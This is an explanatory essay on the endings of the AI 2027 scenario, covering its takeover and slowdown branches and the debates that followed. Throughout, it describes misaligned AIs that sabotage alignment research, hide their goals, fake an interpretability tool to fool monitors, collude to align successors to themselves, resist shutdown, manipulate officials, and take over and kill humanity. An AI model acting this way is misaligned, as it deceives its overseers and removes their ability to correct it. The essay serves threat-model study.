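# The Worlds After Superhuman AI in the Endings of Narrative AI Scenarios

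## What narrative AI scenarios are, and the story the two AI 2027 endings share

A narrative AI scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence might develop and change the world, specific enough that a reader can check or dispute it. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). It begins in mid-2025 and continues past the arrival of superintelligence, which means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The part of a scenario set after superhuman AI exists is its ending. *AI 2027* has two endings, which split at a single decision in October 2027, the branch point. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on global problems, calls the work a "narrative forecast" and reports that about a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks.

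A probability forecast gives a number for a narrow question, such as a 50% chance of some milestone before 2029. A scenario commits to one path and describes it in detail, including who steals what and how a committee votes. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story has five steps, and each has an even chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has about a 3% chance. *AI 2027* has far more than five steps, and it presents itself as one of many possible futures. It makes more sense to judge a scenario by whether each step is plausible given the earlier ones, and whether real events are following a similar course, even if at a different speed.

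Scenarios also differ from fiction, mainly in the order of composition. Kokotajlo (2021) argued in *What 2026 looks like* that writers usually start a story from its ending and arrange events to reach it, while reality runs from past to future. Kokotajlo instead wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on top of it, and so on. The team behind *AI 2027* also worked forward period by period, though it wrote the second ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text in a livelier style, said in the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that making the plot feel earned was the easy part. The hard part was that "we also want to be right", and Alexander expected the typical forecast of this kind to end in humiliation.

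### From the 2021 scenario to the present

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now directs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021. He planned to continue the story until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia". He stopped at 2026, having "chickened out", according to the AI Futures Project's forum post on *AI 2027*.

The 2021 story's predictions about technology held up well. More than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo predicted chain-of-thought (models that write out their reasoning step by step), the use of more computing power when answering, $100 million training runs, and sweeping American controls on chip exports. Some developments came earlier than he predicted. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the export controls came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and that AI first beat humans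 at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than 2025. A predicted rise in AI-written propaganda did not happen. This assessment comes from Kokotajlo's own co-authors, so it is probably somewhat generous. The propaganda error matters most for reading endings, because it was a guess about how society would respond to AI, and endings consist largely of such guesses.

From 2025 on, the two endings of *AI 2027* were joined by several stories from other authors that end in takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control over the world that humans cannot take back. *A History of the Future* instead describes aligned AI, slow change and the end of most work by 2040. A group of European scenarios and a pair of stories about "tool AI" (systems that people use as instruments) end without superintelligence or with several powers sharing the world. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published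 another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which a US-China agreement slows AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction.

### AI 2027 up to the vote

The main actor in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain, a fictional American company invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its rivals trail it by three to nine months. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the world's largest datacenters to get the compute it needs, meaning the chips and processing power that train and run AI. It devotes much of that compute to developing AI that speeds up AI research. If this works, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI.

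AI 2027 tracks the intelligence explosion with a "progress multiplier". In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, which means that a week of research with AI help improves algorithms as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier leaves out growth in compute, which accounts for about half of AI progress and continues at its normal pace. So when the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, total progress is only about five times as fast as before.

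China is the other main actor. In mid-2026 its leadership, with about 12% of the world's AI compute, starts to merge the country's AI research into one collective under DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese company, and sends most new chips to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. The thieves use insider credentials to copy roughly 4% of the file from each of about 25 servers, and the active part of the operation takes under two hours. Retaliatory American cyberattacks do little damage, and DeepCent, with a strong model to build on, stays close behind OpenBrain.

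In March 2027, thousands of Agent-2 copies help OpenBrain make the breakthroughs behind Agent-3. One breakthrough lets the model pass its internal vectors of numbers back to itself instead of writing its reasoning as text. This "neuralese" carries far more information than words do, and people cannot read it. Much of the later plot depends on the guess that AIs will reason this way. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

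OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, since coding was never the sole bottleneck. The story's later milestones follow within nine months:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
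| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

These dates are from the race ending. The last two fall after the October branch point, so only the first two belong to the shared story. AI 2027 says the climb from research engineer to superintelligence could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster than it depicts.

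By August the White House understands what is happening. OpenBrain's multiplier is 25, compared with 10 for DeepCent. China is two months behind and has 10% of the world's compute, while American companies have 70%. Chinese overtures about an arms control treaty fail. American officials draw up plans to seize rival companies' datacenters for OpenBrain and, as a last resort, to attack Chinese datacenters.

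Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy at human speed does AI research better than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Experiments still need chips, so algorithmic progress speeds up only about 50-fold, to a year of progress every week.

Agent-4 is also misaligned. An AI is aligned when it has the goals and principles its developers intended, which OpenBrain sets out in a document called the Spec. Developers cannot write goals into the model directly. They can only reward behavior and hope that the intended goals take hold, and in the story this gradually fails. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, though inclined to flatter. Agent-3 is honest only where training can check its answers, because elsewhere a claim that only looks honest earns the same reward as an honest one. Agent-4 goes through much more training on hard tasks and develops drives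 to do AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, with almost no concern for what humans want. It secretly underperforms on the alignment research that might expose it, and it plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the Spec. AI 2027 says that the field has no consensus on what goals such systems would develop, and it adopts one hypothesis to make the story concrete.

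OpenBrain's researchers find circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. When they add random noise to copies of the model, performance on some alignment tasks improves, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover where it has no reason to. The team has also deliberately built misaligned models and found that its methods would neither cure nor reliably detect this kind of scheming, so a clean safety record proves little, though this doesn't prove that Agent-4 is scheming. Skeptics reasonably reply that probes often raise false alarms and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little damage on secure servers with Agent-3 watching it. But Agent-4 is much smarter than its monitors and by then runs the company's cybersecurity, which weakens that reply.

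In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A public backlash follows, Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House, worried about the power of both OpenBrain and its AI, sets up the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company and government leaders that controls the AI. The safety researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would erase the two-month lead over the Chinese project, unless the government sabotages that project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's CEO proposes adding safety training while development continues at almost full speed.

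In both endings of AI 2027, Agent-4 is misaligned and a few powerful people decide whether to keep using it. The committee votes six to four to keep it in use in the race ending, and six to four against in the slowdown ending. AI 2027 therefore explores what follows from one choice about a dangerous AI, and doesn't cover what happens if the AI turns out to be safe.

### What the authors have said about 2027

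Many readers took the title AI 2027 as a confident prediction. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode), but their medians, the years by which they put the chance at 50%, were later. A long tail of late dates can put a forecast's median well after its mode. At publication, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years later than in the story. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before the scenario came out, which Astral Codex Ten acknowledged in its subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The authors added a clarifying note to the website in November 2025 and published a longer correction of press reports in January 2026. According to Longterm Wiki, the correction's main point was that they had never been confident that AI matching top human experts would arrive in 2027.

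Since then they have used the scenario to track the pace of AI progress, checking whether events are still roughly on its path and stretching or compressing the remaining dates to fit the speed so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Company revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while AI's speedup of software research was behind. At 65% of the pace, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and a bit later once they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff.

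In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers) earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) followed in August. It estimated that reality was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed and identified one clear miss: China had apparently not merged its AI companies or backed a single national effort. This matters for the endings because the pressure on the committee comes from a Chinese rival two months behind. The scenario's six-month capability gap for mid-2026 was close to the roughly seven months that the team found.

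The most recent estimate, from 10 November 2026, gives the earliest dates since the scenario was published. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as in the story, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

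The update relies heavily on METR's report, was written quickly, and includes a warning about possible modeling errors. Its simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the story's date of August 2027 is near the early end. Automating white-collar work also requires less capable AI than superintelligence, which the scenario places in December 2027.

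## The race ending of AI 2027: prosperity, takeover and a civilization without humans

In the race ending, the Oversight Committee keeps Agent-4 in use. OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains the model a little, and the warning signs go away, but Agent-4 keeps its goals and hides them more carefully. Life for most people keeps getting better until Agent-4's successors kill everyone less than three years later.

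### Late 2027: Agent-5 wins the government's trust

Agent-4's main assignment is to design the next model, Agent-5. It wants a loyal successor, so it now has its own alignment problem. In *AI 2027* it solves this problem in about a month, although OpenBrain's researchers never solved theirs. The difference is mostly labor. Agent-4's 300,000 copies run at 60 times human speed and do about 1.5 million researcher-years of work every month. OpenBrain has perhaps ten human alignment researchers with access to the secret work. They also have many copies of Agent-3, but Agent-3 can't reliably tell a good solution from one that only looks good.

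Agent-4 also picks an easier alignment target than the humans did. Its own values are conflicting drives, and it doesn't know which it would endorse after more thought. So it gives Agent-5 a single goal, to "make the world safe for Agent-4". That means gathering power and resources and removing threats, so that the collective of Agent-4 copies can work out later what it wants. The project is fairly easy to hide, because research on aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 looks much like research on aligning it to the Spec.

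Agent-4 builds Agent-5 using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes what it computes. Agent-4 starts with tiny networks, finds readable algorithms that do the same thing, scales up the methods that work, and then applies them to itself. Agent-5 is partly a neural network and partly a program written in very long, arcane code. At AI research, each copy exceeds the best human genius by twice as much as that genius exceeds a typical OpenBrain scientist. The 400,000 copies share one memory.

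This is one of the shakier steps, because nobody knows whether a large network can be rewritten this way, let alone in a month with a limited supply of chips for experiments. AI 2027 answers the point about chips by noting that interpretability needs less computing power and more thinking than other research, which suits a huge workforce of AIs. But the plot may not depend on this step as much as it seems. If Agent-4 had failed, Agent-5 would have had some third set of goals, and people would probably have been no safer.

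OpenBrain monitors Agent-5, but the monitors are weak. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, because Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4 and managers find it hard to justify paying more for a less capable AI. Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, which has designed much of the monitoring system itself. In a note, *AI 2027* describes a fake interpretability tool that Agent-5 prepares as evidence for the committee. The tool gives correct readings in every test case but always reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

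In November humans get another chance to stop. DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened the General Secretary with their own case that the AIs are misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public favors talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. Agent-5 doesn't have to trick anyone into this decision, because the people involved already want to win.

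By December, senior officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most of them do for hours a day. Agent-5 gives better advice than any human aide, but it slightly biases that advice and arranges favors between politicians. It uses something like blackmail only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught. People who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who do.

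Kokotajlo's team deliberately left out mind control. They don't claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and they think the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 has a plausible story about its own trustworthiness that many important people already believe, and it can produce supporting evidence faster than anyone can check it. In an interview with Kokotajlo, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat said that an AI that sells Coca-Cola slightly better than an advertising agency doesn't thereby control a democracy (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Kokotajlo agreed, and said that one has to ask case by case how much real power each superhuman skill would bring.

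Officials who get excellent advice from Agent-5 every day could plausibly go from relying on it to obeying it. The public's change of heart is harder to believe. In October 2027 one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority. By the holidays politics has become "friendlier and less partisan" and the mood is very optimistic. New apps and a booming economy might eventually change opinion that much, but in the story it takes only about ten weeks.

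According to the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future. So the takeover, in the sense of people losing that control, comes well before anyone dies.

### 2028 and 2029: lost jobs, a peace deal and a life of leisure

Agent-5 thinks at about 200 times human speed, so by mid-2028 a subjective century has passed inside the collective. OpenBrain releases it to the public after a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. The scenario's notes add that this safety case is true. Agent-5 won't help terrorists, but that has no bearing on its own goals.

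Many people lose their jobs and are "happy to be replaced". Copies of Agent-5 inside government manage the transition skillfully, tax revenue grows as fast as the economy, and politicians who take Agent-5's advice become unusually generous to people without work. Kokotajlo gave Douthat a less flattering version, in which people protest losing their jobs and companies and governments buy them off with handouts. In both versions, the money comes from AI-run production and the recipients have nothing left to bargain with. People joke about those who warned about AI, since the disasters they predicted haven't happened.

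Meanwhile, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. The Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both governments take humans out of military decisions and set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and ordinary rules don't apply. By 2029 both countries have so many new weapons that the rest of the world is horrified.

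Early in 2028, the Chinese model DeepCent-2 recognizes that its American counterpart, Agent-5, is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. The two AIs have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. The public peace deal of 2029 carries out this private agreement. The American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, and tell both governments that it will want both countries, and everyone else, to flourish. Each country then replaces its old AI with Consensus-1 on all its chips, under international monitoring.

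AI 2027 explains why a swap like this could hold without any trust. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the treaty-bound AI, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. Hiding a datacenter gets riskier as the swap goes on, because the cheater's own machines will search for it. The mechanism would work just as well for an honest treaty, provided that people could align a superintelligence. In the race ending they can't, so Consensus-1 inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs that created it.

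DeepCent-2 is the only party that understands what Agent-5 is up to, so it could arguably warn Beijing and ask for something in return. The scenario doesn't explore this option. DeepCent-2 likely keeps quiet because evidence against Agent-5 would also be evidence against DeepCent-2, which has the same kind of history. People disagree about whether AIs with different goals would find it easier to deal with each other than with humans. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one commenter argued that coordination is hard for game-theoretic reasons and that AIs could trade with humans too. Another replied that colonial powers fought one another constantly and still subdued everyone else.

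After the deal, the world of late 2029 looks wonderful. Most diseases have cures, nobody is poor, international relations are more stable than ever, and the Dow Jones has passed one million. People realize that they are obsolete. A few niche trades still sell things to the robot economy, such as old equipment for scrap. Everyone else either relaxes on an "incredibly luxurious universal basic income" or goes through the motions of a job, including leaders and managers. Some people remain scared or unhappy and can post about it online, but most prefer the new entertainment. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity if they chose to.

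### Why the AI waits

Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup as early as December 2027, but it waits because people still have nuclear weapons, have more physical power and could probably shut it down. A note in *AI 2027* explains that starting to colonize space a few years later would lose Agent-5 only a tiny fraction of the universe it could ever reach, while a failed coup might let humans stop it for good. An AI with very long-term goals should therefore care much more about reliability than about speed. Consensus-1 reasons the same way in 2029 and waits even longer, since every month of growth improves its odds.

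Agent-5 also needs people for a while. In 2028 it directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build the factories. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, has similarly argued that an AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, and that getting all the people with the necessary skills to cooperate would be harder than persuading a smaller, hand-picked group. By 2030 robots do all the work, so the AI no longer needs human workers.

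Agent-5 gains control by being useful, so it does the most good in the same months that it gains the most control. Kokotajlo told Douthat that everything will seem to be going well to the people in charge, because the AIs are "biding their time" until they have enough hard power to stop pretending.

Good results are a poor test of alignment if a scheming AI would produce them too. Suppose someone thinks Consensus-1 is equally likely to be aligned or scheming. If either kind of AI would behave well for the next hundred weeks, then a hundred good weeks leave the odds at fifty-fifty. In the story, people still grow more confident with every week that passes without treachery. Good weeks can rule out a scheming AI that is reckless or overrates its own strength, but not one that is patient.

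The notes include a short imagined argument that shows a difficulty with this reasoning. A worrier says that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases and that some assumptions look subtly flawed. The other person replies that nothing bad has happened and that the worrier is refusing to admit a mistake. If good behavior can never count as evidence of good intentions, the worrier's position starts to look impossible to refute. But evidence could have settled the question earlier. In the autumn of 2027, Agent-4 was still making mistakes, and probes and noise tests picked up some of them, but OpenBrain responded with fixes that removed the symptoms. Kokotajlo drew the same lesson from the AI models of 2025, which sometimes lied detectably. He was glad that this was happening early, and thought the question to watch was whether the companies' fixes would solve the underlying problem or only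 cover it up.

### 2030 to 2035: the civilization that follows

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the economic zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 has captured governments and the media, so it easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. It builds around the residents for about three months, then decides in mid-2030 that people are too much in the way and kills them all.

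Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. By 2035 Consensus-1 has launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space and formed it into rings of satellites around the sun. The surface of the Earth has become what the scenario calls Agent-4's version of utopia. Nearly every part of it corresponds to something that Agent-4's training rewarded:

| The world in 2035 | The drive it satisfies |
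|---|---|
| Datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders doing hugely successful research | Doing AI research, gaining knowledge, producing impressive results |
| Satellite rings around the sun, robots spreading through the solar system | Acquiring resources, preserving the collective and extending its influence |
| Bred human-like creatures in office-like rooms, reading progress reports and approving of everything | Impressing evaluators and looking good to overseers |
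| Stored genomes and brain scans of animals, plants and people | Gaining knowledge, with "study or revival" as the stated use |
| No living humans | Almost no concern for what humans want |

The creatures that Agent-4 breeds to approve of its work are the strangest feature of this ending, but also the most carefully motivated. In training, Agent-4 learned to produce work that won approval, but not to care about the people who gave it. Once it can arrange the world as it likes, it breeds creatures that supply approval more reliably than people did and with fewer resources. AI 2027 says they are to humans what corgis are to wolves. Agent-4 followed honesty and the Spec's other principles only while that was useful to it, an attitude AI 2027 compares with a CEO's attitude to regulations.

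AI 2027 leaves parts of this future open. Agent-4 had put off deciding which of its drives were its real goals, and Agent-5's mission was to give it time to decide. Agent-4 might eventually conclude that its wish for applause was an urge it didn't endorse, in which case the office creatures would disappear. Consensus-1 also serves a Chinese AI with somewhat different drives, but the scenario barely describes that AI's share of the world. According to a note, the team left out the details because "it didn't seem important".

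AI 2027 also leaves open whether everyone has died. A joking note beside the sentence on brain scans reads, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." That depends on whether a stored copy of a mind preserves the person. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, counts copying a mind without consent as death unless the person would be fine with it on reflection. By that standard, most people in the story have died, though a few might be content to wake up later. The scenario gives no indication that anyone wakes up.

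Another note cites C. S. Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man*, which imagines a generation of "Conditioners" with enough power over human nature to "cut out all posterity in what shape they please". AI 2027 casts Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in this role, since their drives determine what Consensus-1 does with the world long after newer systems have replaced them. In the slowdown ending, according to the same note, the Conditioners are the Oversight Committee. The comparison implies that solving alignment changes who the Conditioners are but doesn't by itself remove them.

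AI 2027 warns that its account of events from October 2027 on involves guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most domains, which it compares to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. The team included the details anyway because an abstract claim that the AI finds some way to win would have taught readers little.

### Would an AI that had already won kill everyone?

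Agent-5's reason for waiting makes the end of the story harder to explain. If the AI loses almost nothing by waiting several years, it should also lose almost nothing by leaving people alive. Consensus-1 has been building around them for three months and could continue. AI 2027 concedes in a note on the satellites that Agent-4 could take its material from Mercury and the asteroids if Earth were special to it and it had to preserve the planet.

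Estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing humanity are very low. Redwood Research's Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Some matter and energy would drift out of the AI's reach during that delay, but well under a billionth of the total. Preserving the whole Earth would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as digital copies might take a trillionth. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

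However, no one has a reason to perform an act of kindness just because it requires little sacrifice. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault wouldn't miss the $77, but he still won't send it to a stranger who asks. Likewise, an AI enclosing the sun would have to want something on Earth before it left a gap for our sunlight.

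Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people could trade for the sunlight. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours of labor to make its own hot dogs and buns and the other needs 50. After they specialize and trade, they need 25 and 45. But this calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. The law doesn't guarantee that people would make better use of a patch of sunlight than the AI would, just as it didn't guarantee that horses would still be worth keeping once cars arrived. If people wouldn't, the AI gains more by taking the sunlight.

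The disagreement is about whether a misaligned AI would care about people at all. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that any one of three things would lead a truly indifferent AI to kill us: harvesting the energy in living things, using up the sun, or preventing us from building a rival superintelligence. He thinks making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

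Christiano thinks AIs are quite likely to end up caring a little about humanity by accident. Humanity would readily spend more than a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on many things it barely cares about, such as preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods it doubts exist. Minds produced by a messy training process probably have messy preferences too, and there are many ways they could care slightly about the civilization that made them.

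A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of one's resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe is still at least a galaxy, and an AI that likes humans a little may like other uses of a galaxy more. Greenblatt replied that some preferences depend on what else the money could buy, while others are more like a commitment to spend a small fraction whatever the alternatives. Humans show the second kind all the time, he argued, and he thought even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics doubted that a trained AI would share this trait, and neither side's arguments settle the question.

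The office creatures are relevant to this argument, although the scenario doesn't use them that way, because they are what slight caring might look like if it went wrong. Soares told Christiano he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he wouldn't count an optimized facsimile as our survival. Agent-4's desire for approval produces such a facsimile. An AI's slight caring about people helps them only if it is directed at the actual people and at what they themselves want.

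Greenblatt's other reason for hope is that the AI might trade with someone more powerful than humans. Aliens it eventually meets might reward it for having kept humans alive. So might parties it never meets, through acausal trade, in which each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. In the comments, Greenblatt said that the AIs in the race ending could probably have worked out such trades before they killed anyone. A skeptical commenter replied that a cautious AI could satisfy most of these trading partners with stored copies of people, since it could reconstruct living people later for any that wanted them. Consensus-1 does keep such copies, as scans, whatever its reasons, and they would also suit an AI whose parent hasn't finished deciding what it values.

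Christiano lists three likely reasons for an AI to kill everyone. Powerful AIs might be at war with each other, and a few days' head start might decide the outcome. A weak AI might have no other way to secure a takeover. An AI might also have particular preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth into a giant datacenter. He thinks each of these is more likely than an AI killing people for their resources out of pure indifference.

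The race ending removes two of the best motives on that list. Consensus-1 has had no rival since the deal of 2029, and after its long wait it is no longer weak. Greenblatt noted in the comments that killing people at the end of the story made almost no difference to the AI's prospects of taking over, and that killing many of them earlier would only have provoked a stronger response. Soares's worry about a new rival AI still applies in principle, but another commenter worked out that several superintelligent guards per person would take few resources compared with the food and energy that people need anyway. The remaining motives are indifference and a desire to cover the Earth with laboratories. AI 2027 describes Agent-4 as having about as much concern for human preferences as most people have for those of insects. The killing follows from that premise, but it probably wouldn't happen if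 Agent-4 had even a slight concern of the right kind.

Greenblatt roughly estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about an 85% chance that they had at least a small motive to keep people alive. He put the chance that small motives would not be enough at about 20%, since the AIs might be impatient, race one another, or never get around to acting on so minor a wish. After adding deaths during the takeover and a small chance of AIs that actively want people dead, he estimated a 25% chance of extinction and expected about half of the people alive to die. He later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from perhaps 25% to 35%. A reader on the Redwood Research site accepted the structure of the argument but gave no more than a 10 to 15% chance that the AIs would care even a little.

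By Greenblatt's estimates, the race ending is a real possibility but not the most likely result of a takeover. Some critics also doubt that AI could kill people so easily. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people would have superhuman defensive technology by then. Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about the death toll should change anyone's actions much, because people who survived a takeover would still have lost control of the future. The scenario dates that loss to December 2027.

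## The slowdown ending of AI 2027: abundance, basic income and rule by a committee

In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee votes to slow down and reassess Agent-4. Within two years, poverty has disappeared, many diseases have cures, and a superintelligence does what the ten to twenty people in charge of it want.

OpenBrain first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, which forces them to write to one another in English. Researchers then question isolated copies about their earlier work, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, so it is less capable but can't plot unnoticed. The team reads this reasoning to learn how to train Safer-2 to have the right goals, and each model helps check the next, up to the superintelligent Safer-4 in April 2028.

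### One project and one committee

The switch to a weaker model uses up OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. In November 2027 the President responds by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. He shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and has them sell OpenBrain most of their compute, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders could fight this in court, but they accept it in exchange for a place in the merged project.

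The new Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee has to approve any change to the Spec, and its formal orders outrank those of any individual leader. The AIs may not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Every member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AI, so no member can use its superhuman abilities to plot against another. These rules protect the members from one another but do much less to protect anyone else from the committee as a whole.

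Some committee members fantasize about taking over the world, though they would describe it differently. In the notes to *AI 2027*, an executive reasons that someone has to act before the President makes the AIs loyal to himself, while the President reasons that nobody voted for the CEO. The simplest way to take over would be for a few executives and security staff to train the AIs to obey them while appearing to serve everyone, and then order those AIs to build the same secret loyalty into their successors.

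Nobody tries it in 2027. Some of the people who could are decent, and others fear that their allies would back out. The readable reasoning also helps, because a method that exposes hidden misalignment will expose a hidden loyalty too. This protection weakens fairly soon, because people can't follow Safer-3's reasoning directly and have to rely on Safer-2 to check it.

### "We win, they lose"

By February 2028, Safer-3 is better than the best human experts at nearly everything, and the President consults it on foreign policy. It describes three strategies for America: hold back and let China overtake it, race ahead until it can crush China, or make a deal. The President chooses to race. Both countries open special economic zones and convert factories to make robots and weapons.

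DeepCent also suspects that its AI is misaligned, but it has no time to slow down. Chinese leaders settle for a quick alignment method that looks good to everyone present, and it fails. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats warn that the newest Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is probably faking its loyalty. They offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run a set of American tests in their own datacenters. DeepCent-2, which by then has effectively been running security in those datacenters, passes the tests.

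In July, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without its government's knowledge. In hints it could later deny, it admits that it doesn't care about China and wants to do research and gather resources forever. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training worked, and that its American masters will one day want to fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies, though they aren't yet ambitious enough to realize it.

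The two AIs can trade because DeepCent-2 barely cares what happens on Earth. They divide space roughly according to their power, so Safer-4 gets the property rights to most of it and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state in return for a few percent more of space.

They then write a second treaty for the public, which gives both countries practically everything they want. To enforce it, they design Consensus-1 and new chips that can run only that AI, and both countries replace their hardware in step, as in the race ending. But Consensus-1 also enforces the secret treaty, and this duty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it.

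In the race ending, both AIs deceive their governments. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. American officials sign the peace agreement knowing that the other side's negotiator has betrayed its own government. AI 2027 concludes in a note that they couldn't convince Beijing of this by taking a lie detector test, since China wouldn't trust an American device and DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one. The note doesn't discuss whether the White House would want to convince Beijing, given how much it gains from the arrangement.

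Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* calls the matching deal in the race ending implausible because the two AIs are so unequal and bargaining between them would be so difficult. The same doubt applies here, where OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent. But DeepCent-2 has something to bargain with, because China is making vague threats of war, possibly nuclear war, and DeepCent-2 is already part of its military. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* suggests that superintelligences in this position could probably design a successor that splits the resources fairly. It is more skeptical about the humans, and predicts that both governments would keep doing secret research while appearing to cooperate.

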